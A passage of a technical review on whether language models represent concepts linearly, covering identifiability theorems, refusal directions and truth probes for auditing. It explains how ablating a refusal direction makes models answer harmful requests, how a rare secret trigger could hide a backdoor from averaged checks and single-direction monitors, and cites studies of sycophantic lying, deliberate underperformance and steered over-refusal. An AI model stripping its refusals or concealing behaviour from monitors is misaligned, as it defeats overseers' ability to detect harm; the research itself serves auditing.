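Step 2 of the proof also limits what auditors can learn from the last layer. The vector *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) is a list of *d* log-odds, and when *L* is invertible, *f*(*x*) can be computed from that list. The score of every linear probe on the last layer is then a weighted sum of next-token log-odds, so anyone who can see all the model's next-token probabilities could calculate it without looking inside the model. An auditor looking for information that the model has computed but that isn't reflected in its predictions has to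 look at earlier layers.

Even in the last layer, a relation up to an arbitrary linear map is not enough for tools that depend on lengths and angles, which such a map can change. For example, directional ablation of the activation (1, 0) along the direction (1, 1) removes its component in that direction and leaves (0.5, −0.5). If the linear map *A* doubles the first number, another model with identical predictions has the activation (2, 0) and the corresponding direction (2, 1). Directional ablation there gives (0.4, −0.8), whereas applying *A* to the first model's result would give (1, −0.5). The same ablation can therefore make the two models' predictions differ.

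SAEs have the same problem. Yao and colleagues point out that one could transform an SAE's dictionary along with the activations without changing any of its feature values. But SAE training minimises squared reconstruction error, and a linear map generally changes which errors are large. A new SAE trained on an equivalent model could therefore learn different features.

### Real models only come close

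No two separately trained language models have exactly the same output distribution. They would if both matched the true distribution of text, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons not to expect this. A fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can express, and the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can't match a distribution in which some sequences don't occur. The theorems also require both models to use the same vocabulary, and models from different companies usually have different ones.

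*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with nearly equal predictions may or may not have nearly linearly related activations, depending on how the difference between their predictions is measured. Training a language model amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log-loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that have a KL divergence as close to zero as desired but whose activations no linear map can match up.

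Two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions even when their activations are almost linearly unrelated. For example, an image classifier might place its classes at different points around a circle, with the activations for each class clustered together and a class vector pointing towards each cluster. A second classifier could have the same classes in a shuffled order. If the class vectors are long, both classifiers put almost all their probability on the same class for every image. They rank the other classes differently, but those have such small probabilities that they barely affect the KL divergence. In one simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations and 0 when they are linearly unrelated, never rose above 0.001.

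Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten classes with a two-dimensional last layer. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weak evidence about language models. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close, and such rearrangements are probably much easier with ten classes in two dimensions than in thousands of dimensions. In a separate toy task, wider networks ended up with more similar predictions and more similar activations. But the construction by Nielsen and colleagues works when only a few next tokens are plausible, which they note is often the case in text.

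They also found a distance measure under which closeness does guarantee similar activations. If the distance is ε, the dissimilarity of the activations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means equivalent. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for the bound to rule anything out. They think a tighter bound is possible.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, get a guarantee from a simpler measure, the logit distance, which is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, summed over all tokens. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some τ, but the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier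 is at least 23 million. If the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion, the multiplier is about 20 trillion. They also prove that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it (the student) to reproduce a larger model's (the teacher's) output probabilities, usually by minimising the KL divergence. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions without keeping the concepts that linear probes could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the logits kept them better. The experiments didn't include language models, but a company that distils its assistant can't be sure that the smaller model keeps a harmfulness direction just because the two give similar answers.

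### The same function with different insides

All of these theorems concern the last layer, but the tools mostly read activations from middle layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much more closely related by linear maps than the three earlier layers they examined. They expected this because their proof doesn't cover earlier layers. The proof is hard to extend to those layers because the rest of the network can undo almost any rearrangement of a middle layer's activations.

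Suppose a network's middle layer stores two numbers, each 1 or −1. *a* is 1 if a request is harmful, and *b* is 1 if the request is about money. A plain network stores (*a*, *b*), and a probe reads *a* directly. A scrambled network stores (*ab*, *b*) instead, and its next layer recovers *a* by multiplying the two numbers, since *ab*·*b* = *a*. The networks are identical after that, so they produce the same output for every request.

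In the scrambled network, harmful requests have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If all four are equally common, both class means are (0, 0), so difference-in-means finds no direction. No linear probe gets more than three of the four cases right. The activations still fully separate harmful from harmless requests, and the network uses that information, but an engineer with a linear tool would see little of it. No theorem that starts only from a model's outputs can rule out the scrambled network, because its outputs are identical to the original's.

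A non-linear probe would solve this example, but it might do so without the network's help. The activations in an early layer usually retain most of the request, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute whether the request is harmful. Its success would then not show that the network computes this. Intervention experiments have a similar problem. Suppose researchers claim that a network runs a certain algorithm, and they may use any non-linear map to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. If every input has its own activation, some map will assign each activation the value the algorithm would have at that point, even if the network doesn't run the algorithm. If researchers allow only linear maps, their claims are easier to refute, but they will miss scrambled networks.

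### Why training might prefer the plain network

If linearity in the middle layers isn't guaranteed, something about training must explain why researchers find it so often. For the last layer, the gradient, which is the direction in which training nudges the model, gives a partial argument. Suppose the next word should be "queen" and the model splits its probability evenly between "queen" and "king". The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the activation is the correct token's vector minus the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. Here that equals ½(*g*("queen") − *g*("king")), so training on this text pushes its activation towards "queen" and away from "king".

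Training also moves the token vectors, shifting the difference *g*("queen") − *g*("king") in the direction of *f*(*x*). If the activations for texts that call for "queen" and texts that call for "aunt" share a component, both word differences move towards it and then push later activations along it. This feedback would tend to produce a single direction for gender, but the argument isn't a proof. Training changes the weights, which all texts share, so no activation moves freely along its gradient.

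*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops the argument formally. According to Lee and colleagues, it shows that the softmax and the usual training loss promote linear structure in the activations the model uses to predict the next token. The result depends on assumptions about the hidden variables that generate text.

The best evidence that linearity depends on training data comes from studies of factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Researchers test whether a linear map can turn a middle-layer activation for the subject (the country) into the last-layer activation for the object (the capital). Lee and colleagues report that this works well for countries and capitals but poorly for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. In later work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear maps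 tended to work when the subject and object often appeared together in the training data and to fail when they rarely did. It is not yet known whether frequency causes this difference. If it does, and if the pattern extends beyond such facts, linear tools would be least reliable for rare concepts, which may include some of the misbehaviour that auditors most want to find.

Marconato and colleagues point out similar evidence in the last layer, where parallel word differences show up clearly when researchers plot the main directions of variation in real models. Their theorem doesn't guarantee this, because parts of the vectors that never affect the output could vary enough to hide the pattern. They suggest that the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training algorithm might favor well-behaved models among the many that would predict equally well. Nobody has proved which of these is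 responsible.

### What an auditor would need from a theorem

A company would need a guarantee about the layer a harmfulness probe reads to rely on that probe in a new model without retesting it. The scrambled network shows that the model's outputs can't provide this guarantee. The guarantee would have to be based on facts about training, such as the optimiser, the architecture or how often harmful requests appear in the data. Nielsen and colleagues describe even the basic identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

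The guarantee would also have to cover individual inputs. KL divergence and logit distance are averages over a distribution of texts. If an assistant helps with harmful requests only when a secret phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one text in a billion, the assistant's average distance from a safe model can be close to zero. The existing bounds would then allow the two models to have very similar activations on typical text but quite different ones on texts with the phrase.

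## Is refusal governed by a single direction?

No theorem guarantees that middle layers represent concepts as directions, so the evidence for using linear tools there comes from experiments. Refusal is probably the behaviour researchers have tested most thoroughly. Developers train most assistants to refuse harmful requests, and refusals are easy to recognise because they usually contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

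### Removing a direction and adding it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference-in-means vector *r* at each layer. They then kept the vector that most affected refusal on a separate set of requests while changing little else.

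They then added *r* to the models' activations, which made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. When they instead removed the component along *r*, a method called directional ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing.

These tests are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that the direction affects behaviour. Ablation showed that refusal depended on the component along *r*, and addition showed that increasing this component was enough to cause refusal. Each test also helps rule out another explanation for the other's result. Ablation might have stopped refusals by damaging the model in general, but then adding *r* would not be expected to produce fluent refusals. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics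 also barely moved after ablation. Addition alone might have shown only that unusual activations make models apologise, but that would not explain why ablation stopped refusals.

Neither test shows what *r* represents or that it is the only direction involved. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and noted that *r* might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so any difference between the two sets could reflect either harm or refusal.

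### Recognising harm and refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests whose harmfulness doesn't predict whether the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, such as questions that only sound violent. They read activations in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed template tokens that chat software inserts between the request and the reply.

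At each place they computed the mean activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which mean the exceptions (answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones) resembled more. At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by harm, so answered harmful requests resembled refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, the exceptions grouped by refusal, so refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones.

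Difference-in-means therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the cosine between them averaged about 0.1, which is more than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions but less than the average of 0.57 between refused requests and the refusal direction. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer produced a refusal rate of 94%, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer produced 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

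Zhao and colleagues then found a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. So the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction seems closer to a general push towards saying no.

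This affects where a company should place its harmfulness probe. A probe at the end of the template would mostly detect whether the assistant is about to refuse, so it would miss harmful requests that the assistant is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the end of the request and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. Of the harmful requests that the assistant had answered, the detector caught 94% for Llama 2, 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 caught 46%, 37% and 59%. Probing the end of the request helped, but the detector still missed more than 40% of these requests in two of the three models.

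### Cones and independence

Difference-in-means returns only one vector for each pair of datasets, so it can't show whether other directions also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models by optimising each direction's effects on the model's output.

They found whole cones of refusal directions as well as single ones. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are perpendicular vectors, the two-dimensional cone between them contains every sum λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ in which neither coefficient is negative, which is a quarter of a plane. Negative coefficients are excluded because adding the opposite of *b*₁ would make refusal less likely. Every direction in a refusal cone should increase refusal when added and reduce it when ablated. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every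 model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension. Larger models also have higher-dimensional activations, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

A cone of refusal directions could exist even if refusal has only one mechanism. If later layers read refusal along a single direction *r*, five perpendicular directions could each have a cosine of about 0.45 with *r*, and adding enough of any of them would trigger refusal. Ablation is a harder test, since removing one of the five would remove only a fifth of the component along *r*.

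Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for and found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector. But perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. If an early layer writes a signal along *v*, a later layer can read it and write a corresponding signal along a perpendicular direction *r*. Ablating *v* doesn't directly remove the component along *r*, but it removes the signal that the later layer reads, so the signal along *r* never appears. The researchers found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

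They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. By also optimising for this, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means vector and of one another. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, but the effect shrank with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together had more effect than ablating one. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers had no such added effect, which suggests that the independent directions contribute separately while the effects of the difference-in-means vectors overlap.

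An optimiser searching thousands of dimensions may find directions that change refusal but that the network never uses itself. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that changes to the input text alone could suppress one of the independent directions. The network's own computation can therefore affect that direction, though the researchers also needed an optimiser to find those inputs. They acknowledge that training all the directions towards the same target responses may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

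### Many kinds of refusal and one knob

Assistants also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is unclear, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosines between directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions estimated from separate samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

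Yet all 11 directions had similar effects when used for steering. Adding more of any direction made the model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, though some directions needed more strength than others. In one sweep on Gemma, the direction for requests about crime made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to refuse 100% and 66%, respectively, at twice the strength.

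The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma usually replied that it didn't understand, even when the request was clear and harmful. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to say that it was only an AI. These differences were less distinct in Llama and Qwen.

Ablation gave different results. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that a model had refused, drawn from all 11 categories, ablated one category's direction at a time, and counted how many refusals disappeared. Most single-category ablations removed less than a quarter of the refusals, and in Gemma none removed more than 14%. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

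A simplified calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose any two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a request in category A produces an activation of length 1 in A's direction.

- Adding two units along B's direction to a neutral activation moves it one unit along A's direction, as far as a real request in category A would. A larger dose makes up for the poor match.
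- Ablating B's direction from the request's activation removes only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a unit along A's direction, which leaves 0.75. Ablation has no dose to increase, because it has already removed everything along B.
- Ablating the average of 11 such directions leaves about 0.45.

If the model refuses whenever the component along A's direction exceeds 0.6, ablating B's direction changes nothing, but ablating the average of the two directions stops the refusal. So one direction can be enough to switch on a behaviour that several directions carry, because each of them has a component along that direction.

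Joad and colleagues explain the shared component with SAEs. At each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked dictionary entries by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 entries were shared by all 11 categories. But ten of the categories were compared against the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably raised both this overlap and the cosines.

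Two of their results for Gemma are hard to reconcile. When they tested each category separately, ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30–50% of the refusals in categories such as unclear requests. On the mixed set of prompts, ablating a safety direction removed only 1.8% of refusals, although about two thirds of those prompts came from safety or content-policy categories. The two tests used different prompts, so it is uncertain how poorly single directions transfer.

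### The training method changes the mechanism

All these studies used finished chat models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) instead trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate good responses. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added a written chain of reasoning before each decision about safety. Preference training used ORPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to each prompt.

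The table gives the share of 2,000 adversarially worded harmful prompts that got past each model's refusals, and the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that it refused.

| Training | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: harmful answered | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
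| Supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Preference | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training blocked the largest share of harmful prompts in every model, but it made the models refuse about a third of the harmless ones. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost no harmless prompts.

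The methods also changed how the models compute refusal. In all three architectures, the refusal directions after supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after supervised or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning training. To find which parts of the network caused refusal, the researchers copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after supervised training, while after preference training the effect was spread over many of the blocks that process each token separately.

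The effect of steering also depended on the architecture. Steering Llama strongly along the refusal direction reduced its accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions to 0%, from 35.5% for the model given supervised training and 28.5% for the one given preference training. Since guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, the steered models had presumably stopped producing usable answers. Gemma's accuracy changed by no more than about four percentage points under each training method.

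Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method that spreads refusal over many components, lets engineers increase safety without reducing general ability, and lets them correct refusals with small local edits. None of the three methods did all of this, and they call the conflict among these aims a trilemma. The experiments show only that three methods on three models of similar size each missed at least one aim, which doesn't establish that the aims are incompatible. Part of their case against reasoning training is that it makes responses longer and more expensive, which isn't one of the three aims. The comparison is also somewhat noisy, because the preference data had to differ from the data for the other two methods, and because 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to an answer between two supposedly identical runs of one model.

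### What one direction tells an auditor

Suppose auditors looking for a hidden cue find a direction that makes the assistant help with harmful requests when added, and ablating it removes the behaviour from their test cases. This is good evidence that the direction matters in those cases, but ablating it might not stop the behaviour in others.

This matters more for preventing a behaviour than for causing it. Steering along a single direction that overlaps with the relevant ones can produce refusals, given enough strength, but guaranteeing that a behaviour never occurs requires dealing with every route to it. A monitor that reads only one direction can similarly miss cases that express the behaviour mainly along another.

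The refusal studies suggest two further checks. Auditors can repeat the ablation on other categories of cases, since Joad and colleagues found that directions from one category often failed on others. They can also search for other directions that produce the behaviour and intervene on them to test whether they are independent, because a cosine near zero doesn't show independence. Finding no other directions would be weak evidence that none exist, since Wollschläger and colleagues searched specifically for additional refusal directions and could not rule out that their method had missed some.

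## Is there one direction for truth?

Researchers can check a refusal probe against a model's replies, but a reply often doesn't show whether it is false. If a company's assistant tells a customer that a product is in stock, nothing in the sentence shows whether the model's activations contained information to the contrary. A probe that read truth from the activations could catch such a falsehood, but only if it worked on kinds of falsehood missing from its training data.

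### Statements about cities, numbers and words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements so simple that their LLaMA-2 models almost certainly had the relevant information. To decide where to probe, they gave a model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then replaced its activations one at a time with those from a prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the statement true. Replacing activations at the end of the statement had a large effect on whether the model answered "TRUE", so they trained linear probes on those activations.

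In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

Probes might have picked up how likely a sentence is instead of whether it is true. Negated statements help separate the two, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but "France" is a very natural way to end it. For negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 in the largest model. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on statements where probability and truth were opposed, so the truth probes must have used something more than probability.

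Adding the difference-in-means direction to activations made the model treat false statements as true. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text also worked fairly well for this intervention, even though probes built from it classified truth badly. The intervention therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents truth in particular. The statements were also uncontroversial, so the probes could have been detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true.

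Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the probes had not created the structure. On one set of statements, four kinds of probe reached an AUC of 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the same network had random weights.

### Why "not" breaks a simple truth probe

Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this by approximating each activation as

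*a* = *μ* + *τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τpt*<sub>P</sub>,

where *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction *t*<sub>G</sub> points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*<sub>P</sub> points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

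The difference in means between true and false statements is 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) for negated ones. The dot product of *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub> and *t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub> is |*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|², so if the two vectors are equally long, a probe fitted to affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *t*<sub>P</sub> and leaves *t*<sub>G</sub>.

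In LLaMA 3 8B, *t*<sub>G</sub> separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. When Bürger and colleagues left one topic out of training, their detector and logistic regression each classified about 94% of that topic's statements correctly. They also tested the detector on lies that the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The detector classified 94% of 104 clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. They found similar pairs of directions in several other model families.

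The balance between the two directions changes as a model processes a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured it in Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements in early layers had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed in LLaMA 3 8B, the two directions were about equal, and in later layers the general one dominated. The two-dimensional structure therefore looks like a stage in the computation, and a probe placed too early would partly detect the word "not".

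Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements generalize better to their negations in more capable models. The probes failed on negations for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but beat chance on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

### Wording, instructions and difficulty

A probe can fail on new text because its direction no longer fits or because the activations no longer separate true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second explanation by training new probes on each altered version of their statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in Yoda's word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. On simple unaltered statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. In all the model families tested, the AUC fell as statements became less probable under the model, though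 the decline was slight for Gemma 3 4B and steep for Llama 3.1 70B.

When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether statements were true, its performance fell faster than the probes' did. So the alterations affected more than the probes, although heavy typos can damage the name or date that a statement is about. Negation didn't reduce the AUC of retrained non-linear probes, which suggests that the earlier probes failed on negated statements because of the probes themselves, not because information was missing.

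Haller and colleagues found that translation reduced the AUC sharply without making the text more surprising. Bürger and colleagues lost only a few percentage points when they applied their English-trained detector to German. Differences in translation may explain part of the gap, since Bürger and colleagues had a native speaker check theirs, while Haller and colleagues used machine translation.

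Poulis and colleagues found that the direction also depends on what the model has been asked to do. They trained probes on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers. Adding the question also helped probes trained on one-step arithmetic transfer to simple facts, raising their average AUC from 0.96 to 1.0.

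Harder statements were a bigger obstacle. One task was to count how many of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on this task reached an AUC of 0.82 on it, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. For equations with three operations, even a probe trained on the same task reached only 0.59 when the researchers asked the model to judge correctness. The researchers didn't check whether the models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, could answer the questions, and a model that didn't work out the answer would have had no truth value to represent.

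### Different tasks, different directions

Most of these experiments use statements that researchers wrote, but a company usually cares about its assistant's own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They used seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, mostly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between similar general-knowledge tasks, but those for biology and mathematics mostly didn't transfer.

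The cosine between two tasks' probes was usually below 0.5. Sparse probes use only some of the activation's 3,584 numbers, and for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. The best direction for a task also wasn't a weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions.

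"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results, because a cosine somewhat below 0.5 is far above chance in 3,584 dimensions. The failures of transfer are better evidence against a single truth direction. Even so, predicting an assistant's mistakes may differ from detecting falsehood, since a wrong sum and a misremembered date can have unrelated causes. If nothing in the network represents the mistake as a mistake, there is no reason to expect a shared signal for it.

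### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are partly right. They propose that a network contains many truth directions, ranging from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain may find a mixture of these, so a general direction could exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

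The researchers built datasets for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual kinds of lying. In the sycophantic set, the model gave one answer to a science question, then switched to another after a user who claimed expertise endorsed it. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so false statements were expected and the researchers counted *true* statements as lies. They added earlier tests involving insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

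On Llama 3.3 70B, probes had an AUC above 0.95 within their own domain, and a probe trained on one of the five kinds of truth generally worked on the other four. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, these probes had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying did worse than chance on the five kinds of truth, with an AUC of about 0.28. However, one linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

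A probe that had learned to flag true statements as lies would rank ordinary statements backwards, so the score of 0.28, which is below 0.5, suggests that the probe partly tracked literal truth. Because of how the expectation-inverted set is labeled, a probe for literal truth would have an AUC near 0 on it. The joint probe works on every set, so it cannot be detecting literal truth alone. It may be closer to detecting whether a statement is what the situation calls for.

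To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared probe directions with a Mahalanobis cosine:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w*<sub>A</sub>, *w*<sub>B</sub>) = *w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀ*Σw*<sub>B</sub> / √[(*w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀ*Σw*<sub>A</sub>)(*w*<sub>B</sub>ᵀ*Σw*<sub>B</sub>)],

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This ignores differences between probes along directions in which the activations hardly vary. That matters because the activations had 8,192 numbers but varied substantially in fewer than 100 dimensions. The measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine, so low ordinary cosines between tasks are weak evidence of separate truth signals. However, the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and it is unsurprising that probes with similar scores perform similarly. Computing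 it also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't warn a company about a kind of lie for which it has no examples.

Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth were worse at detecting sycophantic lying after post-training. In two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, the probes had an AUC of 0.74 on both base versions, but 0.62 and 0.59 on the respective chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes the behaviour.

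### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

The difficulty with the expectation-inverted labels is an example of a more general problem, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies in a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

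| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose engineers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. In those rows the last two columns are identical, so training a probe to predict the true value is the same calculation as training it to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally conversations cannot show which of the two it has learned.

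With rivals, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of *a* for truth has an AUC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. For example, a probe that scores 0.1 on truth scores 0.9 on the prescribed answer. A score far below chance therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. The model replied with letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe could not simply read the answer symbol. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000, so the truth was still linearly readable.

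Not every probe trained on allies failed. Such probes scored 0.815 in a Llama model and 0.969 in a Mistral model, both of which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth. Retraining the probe can also create differences that look like changes in the model. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts and trained a new probe for each. These probes' AUCs for truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a separate reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under all 14 prompts.

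The remedy would be harder in practice than it looks in this game. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only ones, and the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the value from a comparison. A mixed probe trained on that version scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it wasn't just reading a copied token. But the directions learned when the prompt stated the value did not transfer reliably to this version, and their AUC fell as low as 0.282 in one model.

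### Truth directions during a conversation

A probe can also stop matching the truth as a conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers to each and trained a probe on the activation at the answer. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples, the probe began to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

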